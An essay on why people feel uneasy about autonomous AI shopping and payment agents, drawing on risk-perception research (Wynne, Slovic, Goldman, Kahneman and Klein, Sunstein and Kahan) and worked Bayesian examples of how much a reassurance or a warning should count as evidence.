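# Public unease about AI autonomy: when it reflects poor communication and when it is a valid warning

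## Two explanations of public unease about AI that acts on its own

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a payment form, with little or no human approval of each step. It can book a flight, for example, whereas a chatbot would only answer questions about flights. The early users in Scripps News' *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (2026) rave about agents that get them a dinner reservation, plan a trip or sort an overfull inbox. To do such tasks, an agent needs access to its owner's computer and accounts. Horne (2026), in *Survey reveals where most of you draw the line when it comes to AI*, compares giving an agent this access to handing over the house keys.

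Suppose a woman wants a winter coat, and her bank offers an agent that will find one and pay for it with her card. The bank tells her the agent is safe. She reads and understands the explanation but still types in the card number herself. Half of the US adults surveyed by the fraud-prevention firm SEON felt uncomfortable letting an agent use their card, even for a purchase they had requested (Bacudo, 2026, *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk*).

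The bank can explain her reluctance in two ways. Perhaps she lacks or has misread some fact, and would relax if someone explained it clearly. Or perhaps she is responding to something real that the word "safe" doesn't cover. The bank should improve its leaflet if the first explanation is right, but if the second is right, it should reconsider the agent or the terms on which it is offered, and a better leaflet might even do harm.

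Telling these two explanations apart requires a few terms. Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out actions without a person deciding each one. A shopping agent that only lists coats has little autonomy, one that fills the basket and waits for approval has more, and one that pays without asking has the most. A hazard is a possible source of harm, in this case software that holds a card number and can spend money. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be, most simply by multiplying the two. If one purchase in 10,000 went wrong and cost the customer $200 (the figures are invented), the expected loss would be two cents a purchase. A one-in-ten-million chance of losing $200,000 has the same expected loss, but many people would accept the first risk and refuse the second. Risk perception is people's own judgement of how dangerous something is, which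 researchers measure through ratings or choices. So the woman and her bank may disagree about what could go wrong, how often, or how badly, and also about whether multiplication is the right way to decide.

### The deficit model

Similar disputes long predate AI agents. The US National Science Foundation (NSF, 1996) described a scene at the gates of a nuclear power plant, where protesters chant "Keep our children safe!" The plant manager asks whether they realise that driving to the protest put them in more danger than an accident at the plant does. The psychologist Paul Slovic thought both sides were somewhat right.

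The manager's retort fits what researchers call the deficit model, the view that public worry about a technology comes from lack of knowledge and will fade once people have the facts. In *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science* (2006), the sociologist Brian Wynne, the model's most persistent critic, traces its first explicit versions to the 1970s, when opposition to nuclear power was growing. Scientists then began to separate the "real" risk, which they believed they understood, from the "perceived" risk that frightened the public.

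Accounts of the model usually cite *The Public Understanding of Science*, a 1985 report by a group that Walter Bodmer led for the Royal Society, Britain's scientific academy. The group wanted more science in schools and newspapers, and it told scientists that they had a duty to explain their work. It also offered reasons why people ask for too much safety. Some people seemed to want nuclear plants with no risk, while accepting far lower safety standards in private transport. A 1-in-100,000 chance of deformity from a whooping-cough vaccine caused considerable concern, yet parents who knew they carried a genetic risk would often accept a 1-in-10 chance of having an abnormal child. The group acknowledged that beliefs about large organisations and personal freedom might partly explain these contrasts, but it attributed much of the difference to ignorance about comparative risks and to the mistaken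 impression that science can deliver absolute safety.

The vaccine example is weaker than the group seems to have thought. Parents who accept the 1-in-10 chance may get a child they could not otherwise have, while those who accept the vaccine get protection against a disease their child might never catch. People who know all the numbers can still weigh these two choices differently.

Whether the group held the deficit model is disputed. Nerlich (2017), in *Digging for the roots of the deficit model*, searched the 1985 text and found no real endorsement of it, explicit or implicit. The name came later, from a draft that Wynne wrote for a workshop in Lancaster in May 1988. The group also wrote that understanding would improve public decisions "not because the 'right' decisions would then be made" but because informed decisions are likely to be better ones. Bodmer and colleagues probably used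 a deficit to explain only the demand for zero risk, and had no general theory of the public. Their evidence on what the public understood was thin. Nearly all of the submissions came from people and bodies professionally involved with science, who agreed unanimously that people outside science understood too little of it.

In 2000 a House of Lords committee criticised the deficit model and called for dialogue with the public instead. The Royal Society, revisiting its old report in 2026, calls this moment pivotal, but Wynne doubts that much changed. He accepts that the public has gaps in its knowledge, as everyone does, including scientists, but disputes that these gaps explain the opposition. He argues that institutions publicly abandoned the model and then kept reinventing it in forms that blame the public, so that nobody has to examine the institution. After officials stopped telling people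 that they did not know the science, they told them that they did not understand how science works and so expected certainty from it, that they did not appreciate the benefits, or that they would trust scientists if they had more information about them.

The older explanation is especially hard to defend for AI, because many in the scientific establishment share the worry. Carlos Frenk and Sheila Rowan, who chaired the new Royal Society (2026) study, list "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence" among today's central concerns, alongside climate change and pandemics.

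Still, critics of the deficit model can go too far. Sturgis and Allum (2004), in *Science in society*, tested both sides' hypotheses with quantitative methods and found that knowledge clearly helps determine attitudes. Bauer, Allum and Miller (2007), in *What can we learn from 25 years of PUS survey research?* (PUS stands for public understanding of science), judged that the attack on the deficit model was a valid criticism of what experts commonly assume but had also confused the issue. Experiments can settle, case by case, whether a given piece of information lowers worry. It is a mistake to use the deficit model to explain all unease.

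### What a count of deaths leaves out

The manager and the protesters may not have meant the same thing by danger. Slovic, in *The Psychology of risk*, reports that experts' ratings of risk closely follow technical estimates of yearly deaths. Lay people can also estimate yearly deaths somewhat as experts do, but their ratings of risk depend more on other things, such as whether a hazard could cause a catastrophe or threatens future generations. This would explain why reciting death statistics so often fails to persuade them, since they may already have had the deaths roughly right.

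Counting deaths also involves choices. In an example Slovic borrows, coal mines became much less risky between 1950 and 1970 as measured by accidental deaths per ton of coal, but marginally riskier as measured by accidental deaths per employee. A government that needs a certain amount of coal will care about the first figure and a union leader about the second, and neither is mistaken. A plain total isn't neutral either, because it counts a child's death the same as that of someone very old, and the death of a person who chose a risk for its rewards the same as that of a neighbour who bore the risk without the rewards.

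Wynne makes a related point about nuclear power. When officials compared its risks with those of driving or cycling, they counted only deaths from the radiation that plants release in routine operation. They left out non-fatal illness, uranium mining, very long-lived waste, the link to nuclear weapons and the threat to civil liberties. A protester worried about waste had not exaggerated the official risk, because the official figure did not cover waste.

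Slovic draws a strong conclusion, that dangers are real but there is no "objective risk" apart from the judgements people build into it. One need not go that far, because both coal figures are facts and anyone can get either of them wrong. A person may pick the fairer measure and then misjudge it a thousandfold. But the argument still supports a more modest objection, that lay people may have reasons which a count of deaths misses, and that somebody has to examine those reasons before calling them errors.

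Deaths are hardly relevant to shopping agents, but whatever the bank counts instead has the same problem. An error rate per purchase leaves out who pays for the errors and how many hours customers spend on the phone getting their money back.

### Four things unease may express

The woman with the coat may have a fact wrong. Perhaps she thinks the agent gives her card number to every shop it visits, when the bank issues a new number for each purchase. If so, a sentence from the bank could put her at ease. Such errors are common. In surveys that Wynne discusses, taken during Europe's dispute over genetically modified crops in the 1990s, more than 30% of people appeared to believe that only modified tomatoes contain genes. That mistake was worth correcting, but it doesn't follow that it was why people objected to the crops.

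She may also be responding to real uncertainty. Horne's publication, *Android Authority*, tried out an agent that works directly on its owner's computer. It found the agent impressively capable, but also saw how the same access could be turned against the owner through "prompt injection", in which someone plants text in a web page or message and the agent takes it for an instruction. If the bank's engineers cannot yet estimate how often such an attack would succeed against their own agent, the customer who worries about it is not mistaken, and a fuller account of what the engineers know would confirm her worry. Testing, time, or a low limit on what the agent may spend could help her.

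A disagreement about values could persist even if everyone knew the exact error rate. It may concern consent (the bank switched the agent on without asking), fairness, or who bears the risk. One Briton in seven fears that an agent could get them into legal trouble, according to TechRadar's *‘You could be responsible for what your AI does’*. If the bank earns a fee on each purchase while the customer answers for the mistakes, she can object to the arrangement precisely because she understands it. When people doubt that an end is important enough to justify the means, Bodmer's group wrote in 1985, "That is for the public, for society as a whole, to decide." Facts can inform that decision and show that a quarrel rests on a misunderstanding of the terms, but they cannot settle what counts as a fair share of the risk.

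Finally, she may distrust the bank, because it is vouching for its own product and she cannot check what it says. Such distrust is usually selective. Wynne finds no indiscriminate mistrust of science among the public, and the Royal Society notes that people in Britain trust university scientists much more than those in industry or government. A customer who distrusts the bank will doubt its reassurances too, so the bank cannot win her trust by adding detail. It would have to behave differently over some time or let someone independent check the product.

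One person can hold all four at once, and many probably do, which makes unease easy to misread. "They sell your card number" is a factual claim that the bank can refute, but a customer may say it because she distrusts banks and it is the first thing that comes to mind. When the bank refutes it, she raises another, and the staff conclude that she is beyond reason. They have treated her distrust as a factual error, the only one of the four that facts alone can resolve. It would have been more useful to ask what would change her mind. A customer who replies "show me where the number goes", one who replies "promise to refund me" and one who would listen only to an outside auditor have three different complaints.

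### Two kinds of communication failure

People often blame lingering unease on poor communication, but that phrase covers two different problems. The audience may misunderstand what is known, or the communicator may hide or overstate it.

The way to correct a misunderstanding is to explain more clearly. The 1985 group gave a good example from Richard Peto. Of 1,000 young people who take up regular smoking, about 250 will die early from smoking, about six will die in road accidents, and about one will be murdered. Readers can understand these proportions without knowing any statistics.

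When a communicator has hidden or overstated something, communicating more clearly makes matters worse, because it gives the audience a clear understanding of something false. Wynne's central charge against scientific and policy institutions is that they have a "culture of denial" about how much their own risk assessments depend on assumptions that may fail, a culture that persisted even after major inquiries into past crises. A communicator can also overstate something without lying. If the bank's engineers have tested the agent only on honest shops, and the marketing department calls it "safe" without mentioning that limit, customers who stay uneasy haven't misunderstood anything, and those who were reassured hold a false belief. When the reassured customers find out about the limit, they also learn that the bank left it out.

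Each fault can make the other worse. Bodmer's group blamed the demand for zero risk partly on a "mistaken impression" that science and technology can deliver absolute safety, and treated this as a gap in public understanding. But the public may have got that impression from people who oversold science. A paragraph later, the group itself complains about advertisers who invoke science to sell washing-up liquid and cars, and Wynne would add the officials who promised more certainty than they had.

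A researcher can detect misunderstanding by asking customers what they believe. Detecting the other fault requires comparing what the company told the public with what its engineers knew, which outsiders can seldom do before something goes wrong.

### Warranted trust

It is more useful to assess each concern about AI agents separately than to ask whether the public is right about them, because people are uneasy for different reasons and some are not uneasy at all. Even a single customer can be wrong about where her card number goes and right that the bank has not tested for planted instructions. Who should pay for an agent's mistakes is a question that may have no factual answer. For each concern, we can ask whether accurate information would remove it and whether it is a valid signal, meaning that it is more likely to occur when a danger or a serious uncertainty is real than when it is not.

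Warranted trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable and honest the trusted party is, is a better goal than the public calm implied by the coarse question. Calm can be as mistaken as alarm. A customer misses this goal if she avoids a reliable agent from an honest bank, or if she gives her card to an unreliable one because the leaflet was well written. Reliability and honesty do not always go together, since a company may build a good agent and exaggerate what it can do, or admit that its agent is not ready. Using an agent also does not show that someone trusts it. Wynne uses the term "as-if trust" for the reluctant acquiescence of people who depend on expert institutions and know that they have little choice. Someone whose employer or bank has moved everything over to agents may use one every day with only this kind of trust.

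People can have warranted trust in a technology without understanding it. A reader who commented on Nerlich's essay gave the example of weather forecasts, which nearly everyone accepts though hardly anyone could explain how they are made. The reader suggested that the critical factor may be that people can quickly check a forecast, since they know by the next evening whether it rained. People can check only part of an agent's work this way. The woman will find out within days whether the right coat has arrived, but she may never find out what else the agent did with her card number and has to rely on what the bank tells her.

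## When a worry or a reassurance counts as evidence

When the bank tells the woman with the coat that its agent is safe, she cannot check this herself, but she can ask how much it should change her mind. Philosophers call a statement testimony when the speaker expects others to take their word for it. This includes reassurances, in which an expert, company or official says that a risk is small or under control. Public unease can work similarly, because worried people may have noticed something even if they cannot say what. A household learns nothing about fires from a smoke alarm that goes off every evening at supper, or from the silence of one that has no battery. Likewise, a worry or a reassurance is poor evidence if people would express it whether or not there was a danger, even if they are sincere.

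### A worked example

The strength of a piece of evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose, in an invented example, that 100 of 1,000 systems are dangerous, so a person who knows nothing else about a system should put its chance of danger at 10%. Suppose also that experts reassure the public about 95% of the safe systems and, because they sometimes miss a fault, 20% of the dangerous ones. That makes 855 reassurances about safe systems and 20 about dangerous ones. A person who hears a reassurance should therefore put the chance of danger at 20 in 875, or about 2.3%.

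Now suppose that the experts work for the seller and would also reassure the public about 90% of the dangerous systems. People then hear 945 reassurances, of which 90, or about 9.5%, concern dangerous systems. These experts may be just as qualified and use the same words, but their reassurance is nearly worthless as evidence, because people would probably have heard it even if the system were dangerous.

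The same arithmetic applies to unease. Suppose the public worries about 90% of dangerous systems and either 60% or 20% of safe ones.

| What someone observes | Dangerous systems (of 100) | Safe systems (of 900) | Likelihood ratio for danger | Chance of danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassurance, from experts who seldom reassure when there is danger | 20 | 855 | 0.20 / 0.95 = 0.21 | 20 / 875 = 2.3% |
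| Reassurance, from experts who nearly always reassure | 90 | 855 | 0.90 / 0.95 = 0.95 | 90 / 945 = 9.5% |
| Unease, in a public that worries about most systems | 90 | 540 | 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5 | 90 / 630 = 14% |
| Unease, in a public that seldom worries about safe systems | 90 | 180 | 0.90 / 0.20 = 4.5 | 90 / 270 = 33% |

The general rule, Bayes' theorem, is easiest to use with odds:

odds of danger afterwards = odds of danger before × likelihood ratio

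A 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 4.5 gives odds of 1 to 2, or one chance in three, as in the bottom row.

Even there, two out of three worries are false alarms, and a critic could easily make the public look foolish. But the worries are still a valid signal and worth following up, because an inspector who examined only the 270 systems that people worried about would find 90 of the 100 dangerous ones.

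Experts' silence can also be evidence, as can the calm of a nervous public. Experts who seldom reassure people about dangerous systems would stay silent about 80 of those and 45 safe ones, so their silence would raise the chance of danger to 64%. Silence from the seller's experts would raise it only to about 18%. People who worry about 60% of safe systems would stay calm about 360 safe systems and only 10 dangerous ones, so the chance of danger when they are calm is 2.7%.

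If the more careful experts reassure while the more selective public worries, the two reactions nearly cancel out. Of the systems that draw both reactions, 18 are dangerous and 171 are safe, so the chance that such a system is dangerous is 9.5%, about what it was at the start. This calculation assumes that the two reactions are independent among dangerous systems and among safe ones. They often aren't, because officials tend to offer reassurance when people are worried.

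Figures like these hardly exist for AI agents, and the starting estimate also matters. A customer who began at 50% would still be at about 17% after the most informative reassurance in the table, and she could reasonably withhold her card. Even so, the example shows why it helps to ask how likely the speaker would have been to give any reassurance if the news were bad.

### Warnings against one's own interest

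People usually give extra weight to a warning from someone who stands to lose by it. In *Experts* (2001), an essay on how a novice can choose between rival experts, the philosopher Alvin Goldman treats it as common sense that if two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to lie, that person's word counts for less. Interests can also distort a sincere opinion. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap doesn't prove that money biased the analysis, since companies may choose to sponsor reports on the drugs they expect to do well. But a reader would still learn more from one of the rare unfavourable company reports than from one that found nothing wrong.

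The likelihood ratio explains why. Suppose the sellers of the 1,000 systems would warn the public about 30% of the dangerous ones and only 2% of the safe ones, because a needless warning costs sales. They would then issue 30 warnings about dangerous systems and 18 about safe ones, so a warning would raise the chance that a system is dangerous from 10% to 62.5%.

The usual reply is that AI companies are a special case. A firm that calls its system dangerously powerful may attract investors and customers by emphasizing its power, and may encourage governments to write rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to meet. If such a firm would also warn in 20% of the safe cases, there would be 180 false warnings alongside the 30 true ones, and a warning would raise the chance of danger only to about 14%. Anyone who hears AI company leaders call for a slowdown has to decide which of these figures is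 closer to the truth.

The wording of a warning can help with this. "Our agent may be too capable" could serve as advertising, whereas "our agent paid a fraudulent shop in three of 100 tests" is unlikely to attract customers. It also matters whether the company gives something up, for instance by delaying a release or supporting rules that would restrict its own products as much as anyone else's. Suspicion of a motive can make a warning uninformative, but it is not evidence that the system is safe, so a customer who discounts the warning completely returns to her original 10%.

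### How a novice can choose between experts

The philosopher John Hardwig argued that a lay person who relies on an expert must do so blindly. Goldman thinks this is too pessimistic. Someone sitting in a parked car with their eyes closed may believe a bystander's description of the traffic, but should stop believing it if they open their eyes and see that the bystander is blindfolded. Lay people can likewise find evidence about an expert's reliability without becoming experts themselves. Goldman lists five kinds that may help: the arguments the experts give, whether other experts agree, how others rate them (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

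Novices often find experts' arguments hard to use because they cannot judge the technical premises. They can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other leaves some unanswered. Goldman counts this as a modest sign that the first expert knows more, but warns that quick, smooth answers may come from coaching.

Agreement among experts is easy to overrate. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Hearing the same opinion from a hundred followers adds nothing to hearing it from the guru. A second expert, Y, adds weight to the opinion of a first, X, only if

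P(Y agrees | X says "safe" and it is safe) > P(Y agrees | X says "safe" and it is dangerous).

Y's agreement with X adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. Someone who agrees with X only 40% of the time still adds nothing if that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong. In the worked example, a reassurance from one careful expert lowered the chance of danger to 2.3%. Reassurance from a second, equally careful expert would lower it to about 0.5% if that expert had tested the system independently, but would leave it at 2.3% if they had only read the first expert's report and repeated it.

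The same condition applies to the public. If a million people are worried because they all saw the same video, their worry may be little better as evidence than that of one person who saw it, while a few hundred customers who each had trouble with their own agent could be strong evidence. Experts across a whole field can also share a bias. Goldman notes that researchers competing for funds may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence, especially to outsiders. In AI, this could affect both researchers whose grants depend on AI seeming promising and those whose grants depend on it seeming dangerous.

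Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence a novice can get. In 2001 an ordinary person could not have known whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. Novices can give an expert credit for a run of such successes, particularly when the questions had many possible answers and luck is an unlikely explanation. Track records are much less useful for rare disasters. An expert who has correctly said "no catastrophe this year" ten times had only two answers to choose from each time, and "no" would usually have been right even if the danger was serious.

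Using these tests also requires some knowledge. A newspaper reader, for example, rarely knows whether two laboratories used the same data, and so cannot tell whether they worked independently. Goldman concludes that the novice's position is often daunting but not always hopeless.

### When experience produces expertise

A qualified, honest and independent expert can still have poor judgement about the question at hand. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out when professional intuition deserves trust. They expected to disagree, because Kahneman had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuitive judgement went wrong, while Klein had spent his studying people such as fire commanders, who often choose a good plan without comparing it with others.

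Kahneman and Klein agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs that reliably go with particular outcomes, and the person must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions, and some could detect a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. Long-term political forecasting doesn't meet the first condition. The experts in Philip Tetlock's long-running study did no better than untrained newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein conclude that such forecasting is impossible.

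Feedback can also mislead. An early 20th-century physician correctly predicted which patients on the ward would develop typhoid. He examined them by feeling their tongues, but he gave them the disease himself because he did not wash his hands between patients.

Expertise often covers only part of a profession. Auditors may be good with accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Kahneman and Klein warn that professionals and those who watch them have difficulty seeing where the skill ends. Confidence is a poor guide because people feel sure when their information is consistent, even if it is flimsy.

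The bank's engineers probably have the same kind of patchy expertise. If the agent makes thousands of purchases a day, they soon find out how often it orders the wrong size. They get much less feedback on an attack that nobody has yet tried, and none on what a later agent with more autonomy will do. When they call all of these risks small with equal confidence, only the claim about sizes rests on experience that trains judgement. The long-run effects of AI are hard to predict, and nobody has had repeated practice at predicting them. This weakens confident warnings as much as confident reassurances, and it gives no reason to assume that the risk is low.

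Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, so their conditions matter less when experts can count or calculate. They cite a review of 136 comparisons, mostly from psychology and medicine, between simple statistical methods and clinicians' judgement. The statistical methods did better in 63, worse in eight and about the same in the rest. An engineer who reports 12 failures in 100,000 test purchases doesn't need a trained intuition, as long as the tests resemble real shopping.

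The nurses could not at first explain how they recognised the infections, and some of the cues they later described to researchers had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A customer may likewise be right that something is wrong with her agent before she can say what it is. But she needs cues and feedback, just as the nurses did, so unease is better evidence when it comes from a customer who has used agents every day for a year than from one who has never tried one.

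### Should regulators follow the public or the experts?

Even when the experts are reliable, it is not obvious that a government should follow them if the public disagrees. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended following the experts in *Laws of Fear* (2005), and started a long argument with Slovic and the Yale law professor Dan Kahan.

In Sunstein's account, people lack the time and information to weigh most risks, so they rely on feelings and on examples that come easily to mind. One result is probability neglect, in which they focus on how terrible an outcome would be and ignore how unlikely it is. A customer who reads about an AI agent that emptied someone's account might fear a one-in-ten-million chance of the same loss as much as a one-in-a-thousand chance. Sunstein would therefore give risk regulation to experts who are insulated from politics and compare costs with benefits. He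 does not regard this as undemocratic, because people would presumably disown such fears if they had the chance to think them through.

Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005), in *Fear of Democracy*, answered that people's views of a risk also reflect their picture of a good society, so experts who set those views aside discard people's values along with their factual errors. Kahan, in *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation* (2008), gives the example of gun control. In one study, 87% of those who opposed stricter gun laws agreed that even if gun control greatly reduced crime, it would be wrong to stop law-abiding citizens from owning guns for self-protection. Better crime statistics would not address their objection. The same vivid event can also push people in opposite directions, which we would not expect if vividness simply inflated fear. After news of a school shooting, some people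 think about the dead children and conclude that guns are more dangerous than they had believed, while others think about the staff, whom the law had forbidden to bring a gun, and conclude that gun control is more dangerous.

Kahan, Slovic and others also ran an experiment on nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small structures. About 80% of the participants had heard little or nothing about it, yet close to 90% had an opinion on whether its risks would outweigh its benefits. Feelings explained more of the variation in opinion among people who already knew something about the subject, and among those who received information before giving their views. If feeling were only a stand-in for missing information, it should have explained less in both groups.

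This result is some evidence against the idea that people rely on unease when they know nothing. But it does not show that the feelings were wise, because information also gives people more ways to defend a first reaction. Kahan says the experiment is not conclusive.

Sunstein's best reply, in *Misfearing* (2006), is that culture influences beliefs in this way largely because people's rationality is limited. People pick up factual beliefs from those around them, and a false belief does not become a value because a value helped to produce it. If a customer's dislike of banks leads her to make a mistake about her card number, officials should respect the dislike but can ignore the mistake. Looking back at the dispute ten years later in *Is cultural cognition an instance of “bounded rationality”?*, Kahan acknowledges that Sunstein's view of the psychology has become orthodox in decision science.

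Kahan gives Sunstein another defence in a blog post, *Secret Ambition of Cass Sunstein* (2005), suggesting that the dry language of costs and benefits helps liberal societies avoid a fight over whose way of life the law endorses. And some values behind a fear deserve no deference. Kahan discusses patients who calmly accept many larger risks of surgery but demand to know whether the surgeon has HIV, and he connects this fear with the condemnation of people they associate with AIDS.

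The best counterargument is that insulated experts have to use values too. Kahan points out that knowing the size of a risk gives them no special insight into what a society's laws should stand for. An expert can estimate the chance that future generations will find a way to deal with nuclear waste, but that estimate doesn't settle whether it is acceptable to leave them the problem. Experts who enter it into a cost-benefit table decide that question without anyone having debated it. Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, add that cultural outlooks also shape experts' assessments of risk.

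Sunstein has the better case on questions of fact, and Slovic and Kahan have the better case on who should decide what a society ought to accept. Experts should estimate how often a shopping agent will make a mistake, if they have had the feedback to do so, but they shouldn't decide alone who pays for the mistakes. This is harder when experts can only say that the failure rate is between one in 1,000 and one in 100,000. Insisting on a figure outside that range is a factual error, but how cautious to be within it depends on what people stand to lose and whether they agreed to the risk.

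Sunstein's proposal would insulate experts from politics so that they don't bend to a frightened public. But it doesn't address their independence from the companies whose products they judge, which matters just as much to the value of a reassurance about AI.

### Six questions for any case

1. Have the experts had feedback? They should be able to point to earlier judgements of the same kind and to what happened afterwards. Years of work on chatbots may be poor preparation for judging an agent that spends money.

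2. Would they have spoken if the news were bad? It helps to look for occasions on which the same people announced a fault or advised against a release. A regulator that has approved every product it ever examined may have been lucky in its applicants, but its next approval is weak evidence.

3. Do experts without a stake agree? They need to have had access to the system and to have tested it themselves. A university researcher who relies on the company's own figures has no stake, but cannot notice what the company left out.

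4. Does the reassurance address the actual worry? A low rate of card theft is no answer to someone who fears paying for the agent's mistakes. Such a reassurance can be accurate and still have a likelihood ratio of one for the danger she has in mind.

5. Does the worry rise and fall with the hazard? If customers are as uneasy about an agent that only lists coats as about one that pays for them, their unease says little about either. If it drops when the bank caps spending at $50 and returns when the bank lifts the cap, they are probably responding to the risk.

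6. Is the dispute about facts or values? One way to find out is to ask each side what it would think if the other's figures were correct. A customer who would use the agent if it made only one error in 100,000 purchases has a factual question, and tests could answer it. If she would still refuse, more tests will not help.

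## Psychometric studies of dread and unfamiliarity

Unease is better evidence of danger when it rises and falls with the hazard, and researchers have to measure it to find out whether it does. Since the 1970s, many have asked people to rate a long list of hazards on a range of qualities, then looked for the dimensions behind the ratings. This approach, called the psychometric paradigm, began as an alternative to using accident statistics to infer which risks the public accepts.

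### Starr's thousandfold difference

In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr estimated the risk of death and the dollar benefit of several things that Americans already did, and took the results to show what risks society accepts. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. Acceptable risk also seemed to grow with about the cube of the benefit, so people would accept around eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

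Starr's data were thin, and people who cited his figures often left out his caveats. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new curves to Starr's own points. In their fit, risk grew with the 1.8th power of the benefit for voluntary activities and with about the sixth power for involuntary ones. The two curves crossed, so no single ratio could describe the gap between them. Starr had only four points for involuntary risks, and had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily because it had no benefit. Otway and Cohen also showed that another way of valuing electricity would cut its benefit from about $1,000 a person to about $100. They accepted that choice and personal control affect which risks people take, but considered any exact ratio speculative.

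Accident records also cannot show what people knew about a risk or whether they could have avoided it. Starr counted motor vehicles as an involuntary risk, though some people drive for pleasure and others because they have no public transport.

### From ratings to a map

For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues asked 76 people directly about 30 activities and technologies, including swimming, food colouring, handguns and nuclear power. The participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands. In *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016), Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study with 83 people recruited online in 2013, and kept as close as they could to the original instructions.

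Some participants considered the risk of dying from each item. They gave the least risky item a 10 and rated the others in proportion, so that a 20 meant twice the risk. Other participants rated benefits in the same way. Everyone then judged whether each item was too risky, and if so how many times safer it would have to be. Finally, they rated all 30 items from 1 to 7 on nine scales:

- whether people take the risk voluntarily
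- whether death comes at once or later
- how well the people exposed know the risk
- how well science knows it
- whether skill or care can avert it
- whether it is new
- whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers
- whether people can think about it calmly or dread it
- how likely a mishap is to be fatal

Averaging the ratings across people produces a table with 30 rows, one for each hazard, and nine columns. Factor analysis replaces the nine columns with a smaller number. If pupils who do well in algebra nearly always do well in geometry too, a single score for mathematics can stand in for both marks. With two factors, the calculation looks for weights and scores such that

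average rating of a hazard on a scale ≈ (scale's weight on factor 1 × hazard's score on factor 1) + (scale's weight on factor 2 × hazard's score on factor 2),

where each rating counts as a distance from that scale's average. A computer finds the numbers that reproduce the table with the smallest errors, and then turns the two axes until each scale depends mainly on one of them. The calculation does not name the factors. The researchers look at which scales have the largest weights and choose a word that seems to fit.

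In 1978, researchers used the name "dread" for the factor that grouped catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and gut-level fear. They called the other factor "unknown risk" because it grouped hazards that were new, delayed in effect, involuntary and poorly understood by science or by the people exposed. A hazard's scores on the two factors determine its place on a map. Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) has the best-known version of this map, with 81 hazards. In that version, lack of control and an unfair division of risks and benefits belong to dread, and hazards that people cannot observe score high on unknown risk.

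The 76 original participants thought that most current risks were too high, but they would accept more risk when the benefit was greater. At least for these participants, that doesn't fit the complaint by Bodmer's group that the public wants zero risk.

Thirty-five years later, Fox-Glassman and Weber found almost the same order of risks and the same two factors, though dread had become more influential and depended more on voluntariness and control. Their participants gave nuclear power an average risk rating of 64, second only to handguns at 77, while motor vehicles got 50. This stability suggests that the 1978 result applies beyond the one Oregon civic group it came from. But the real dangers of many of the 30 items had changed, so ratings that closely followed danger should probably have changed more.

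### Deaths a year

In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein studied four groups: members of the League of Women Voters, students, members of a business and service club, and 15 professional risk assessors. They compared each group's risk ratings with the best technical estimates of yearly deaths from each activity. A correlation of 1 would mean that ratings rose exactly in step with deaths. The correlation was .92 for the experts, .62 for the League, .56 for the club and .50 for the students. Squaring these figures shows that yearly deaths accounted for about 85% of the variation in the experts' ratings but only 25% to 38% in the lay groups' ratings.

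The researchers could predict the League's and students' ratings almost perfectly once they added dread, the chance that a mishap would be fatal, and people's estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years. Nuclear power shows why the estimates for disastrous years mattered. Almost 40% of respondents expected it to kill more than 10,000 people in such a year, and more than 25% expected at least 100,000 deaths. The US government's Reactor Safety Study had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, and that the odds against it happening in the next year were about two million to one. Its death toll is not quite comparable with the respondents' estimates, because prompt deaths exclude later deaths from cancer.

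The correlations support Slovic's point that experts and lay people mean different things by "risk", even when the instructions mention dying. They are much weaker evidence that the experts were right. The sample included only fifteen experts, and an expert who repeats the official estimates will agree with them whether or not they are accurate. The researchers also found death estimates for only 25 of the 30 items. They had counts of actual victims for handguns and commercial aviation, but the estimates for nuclear and fossil-fuel power stations rested on uncertain inferences about processes that nobody fully understood. The estimates were therefore least reliable for nuclear power, where the League and the experts disagreed sharply.

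Some beliefs about risk are mistaken however risk is defined. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes experiments in which people thought accidents killed as many Americans as diseases, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. They also thought homicide killed about as many people as stroke, when stroke killed about 11 times as many.

Experts made errors of a different kind. Seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could go before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, but none of the ranges contained it. In another experiment, car mechanics with about 15 years' experience looked at a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. The researchers had removed several major branches, such as the battery or the ignition. The mechanics should have assigned those failures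 to "all other problems", but they were barely better than lay people at noticing what was missing. An engineer with a neat list of the ways a shopping agent can fail may also overlook what the list omits and think the agent is safer than it is.

### What one accident can reveal

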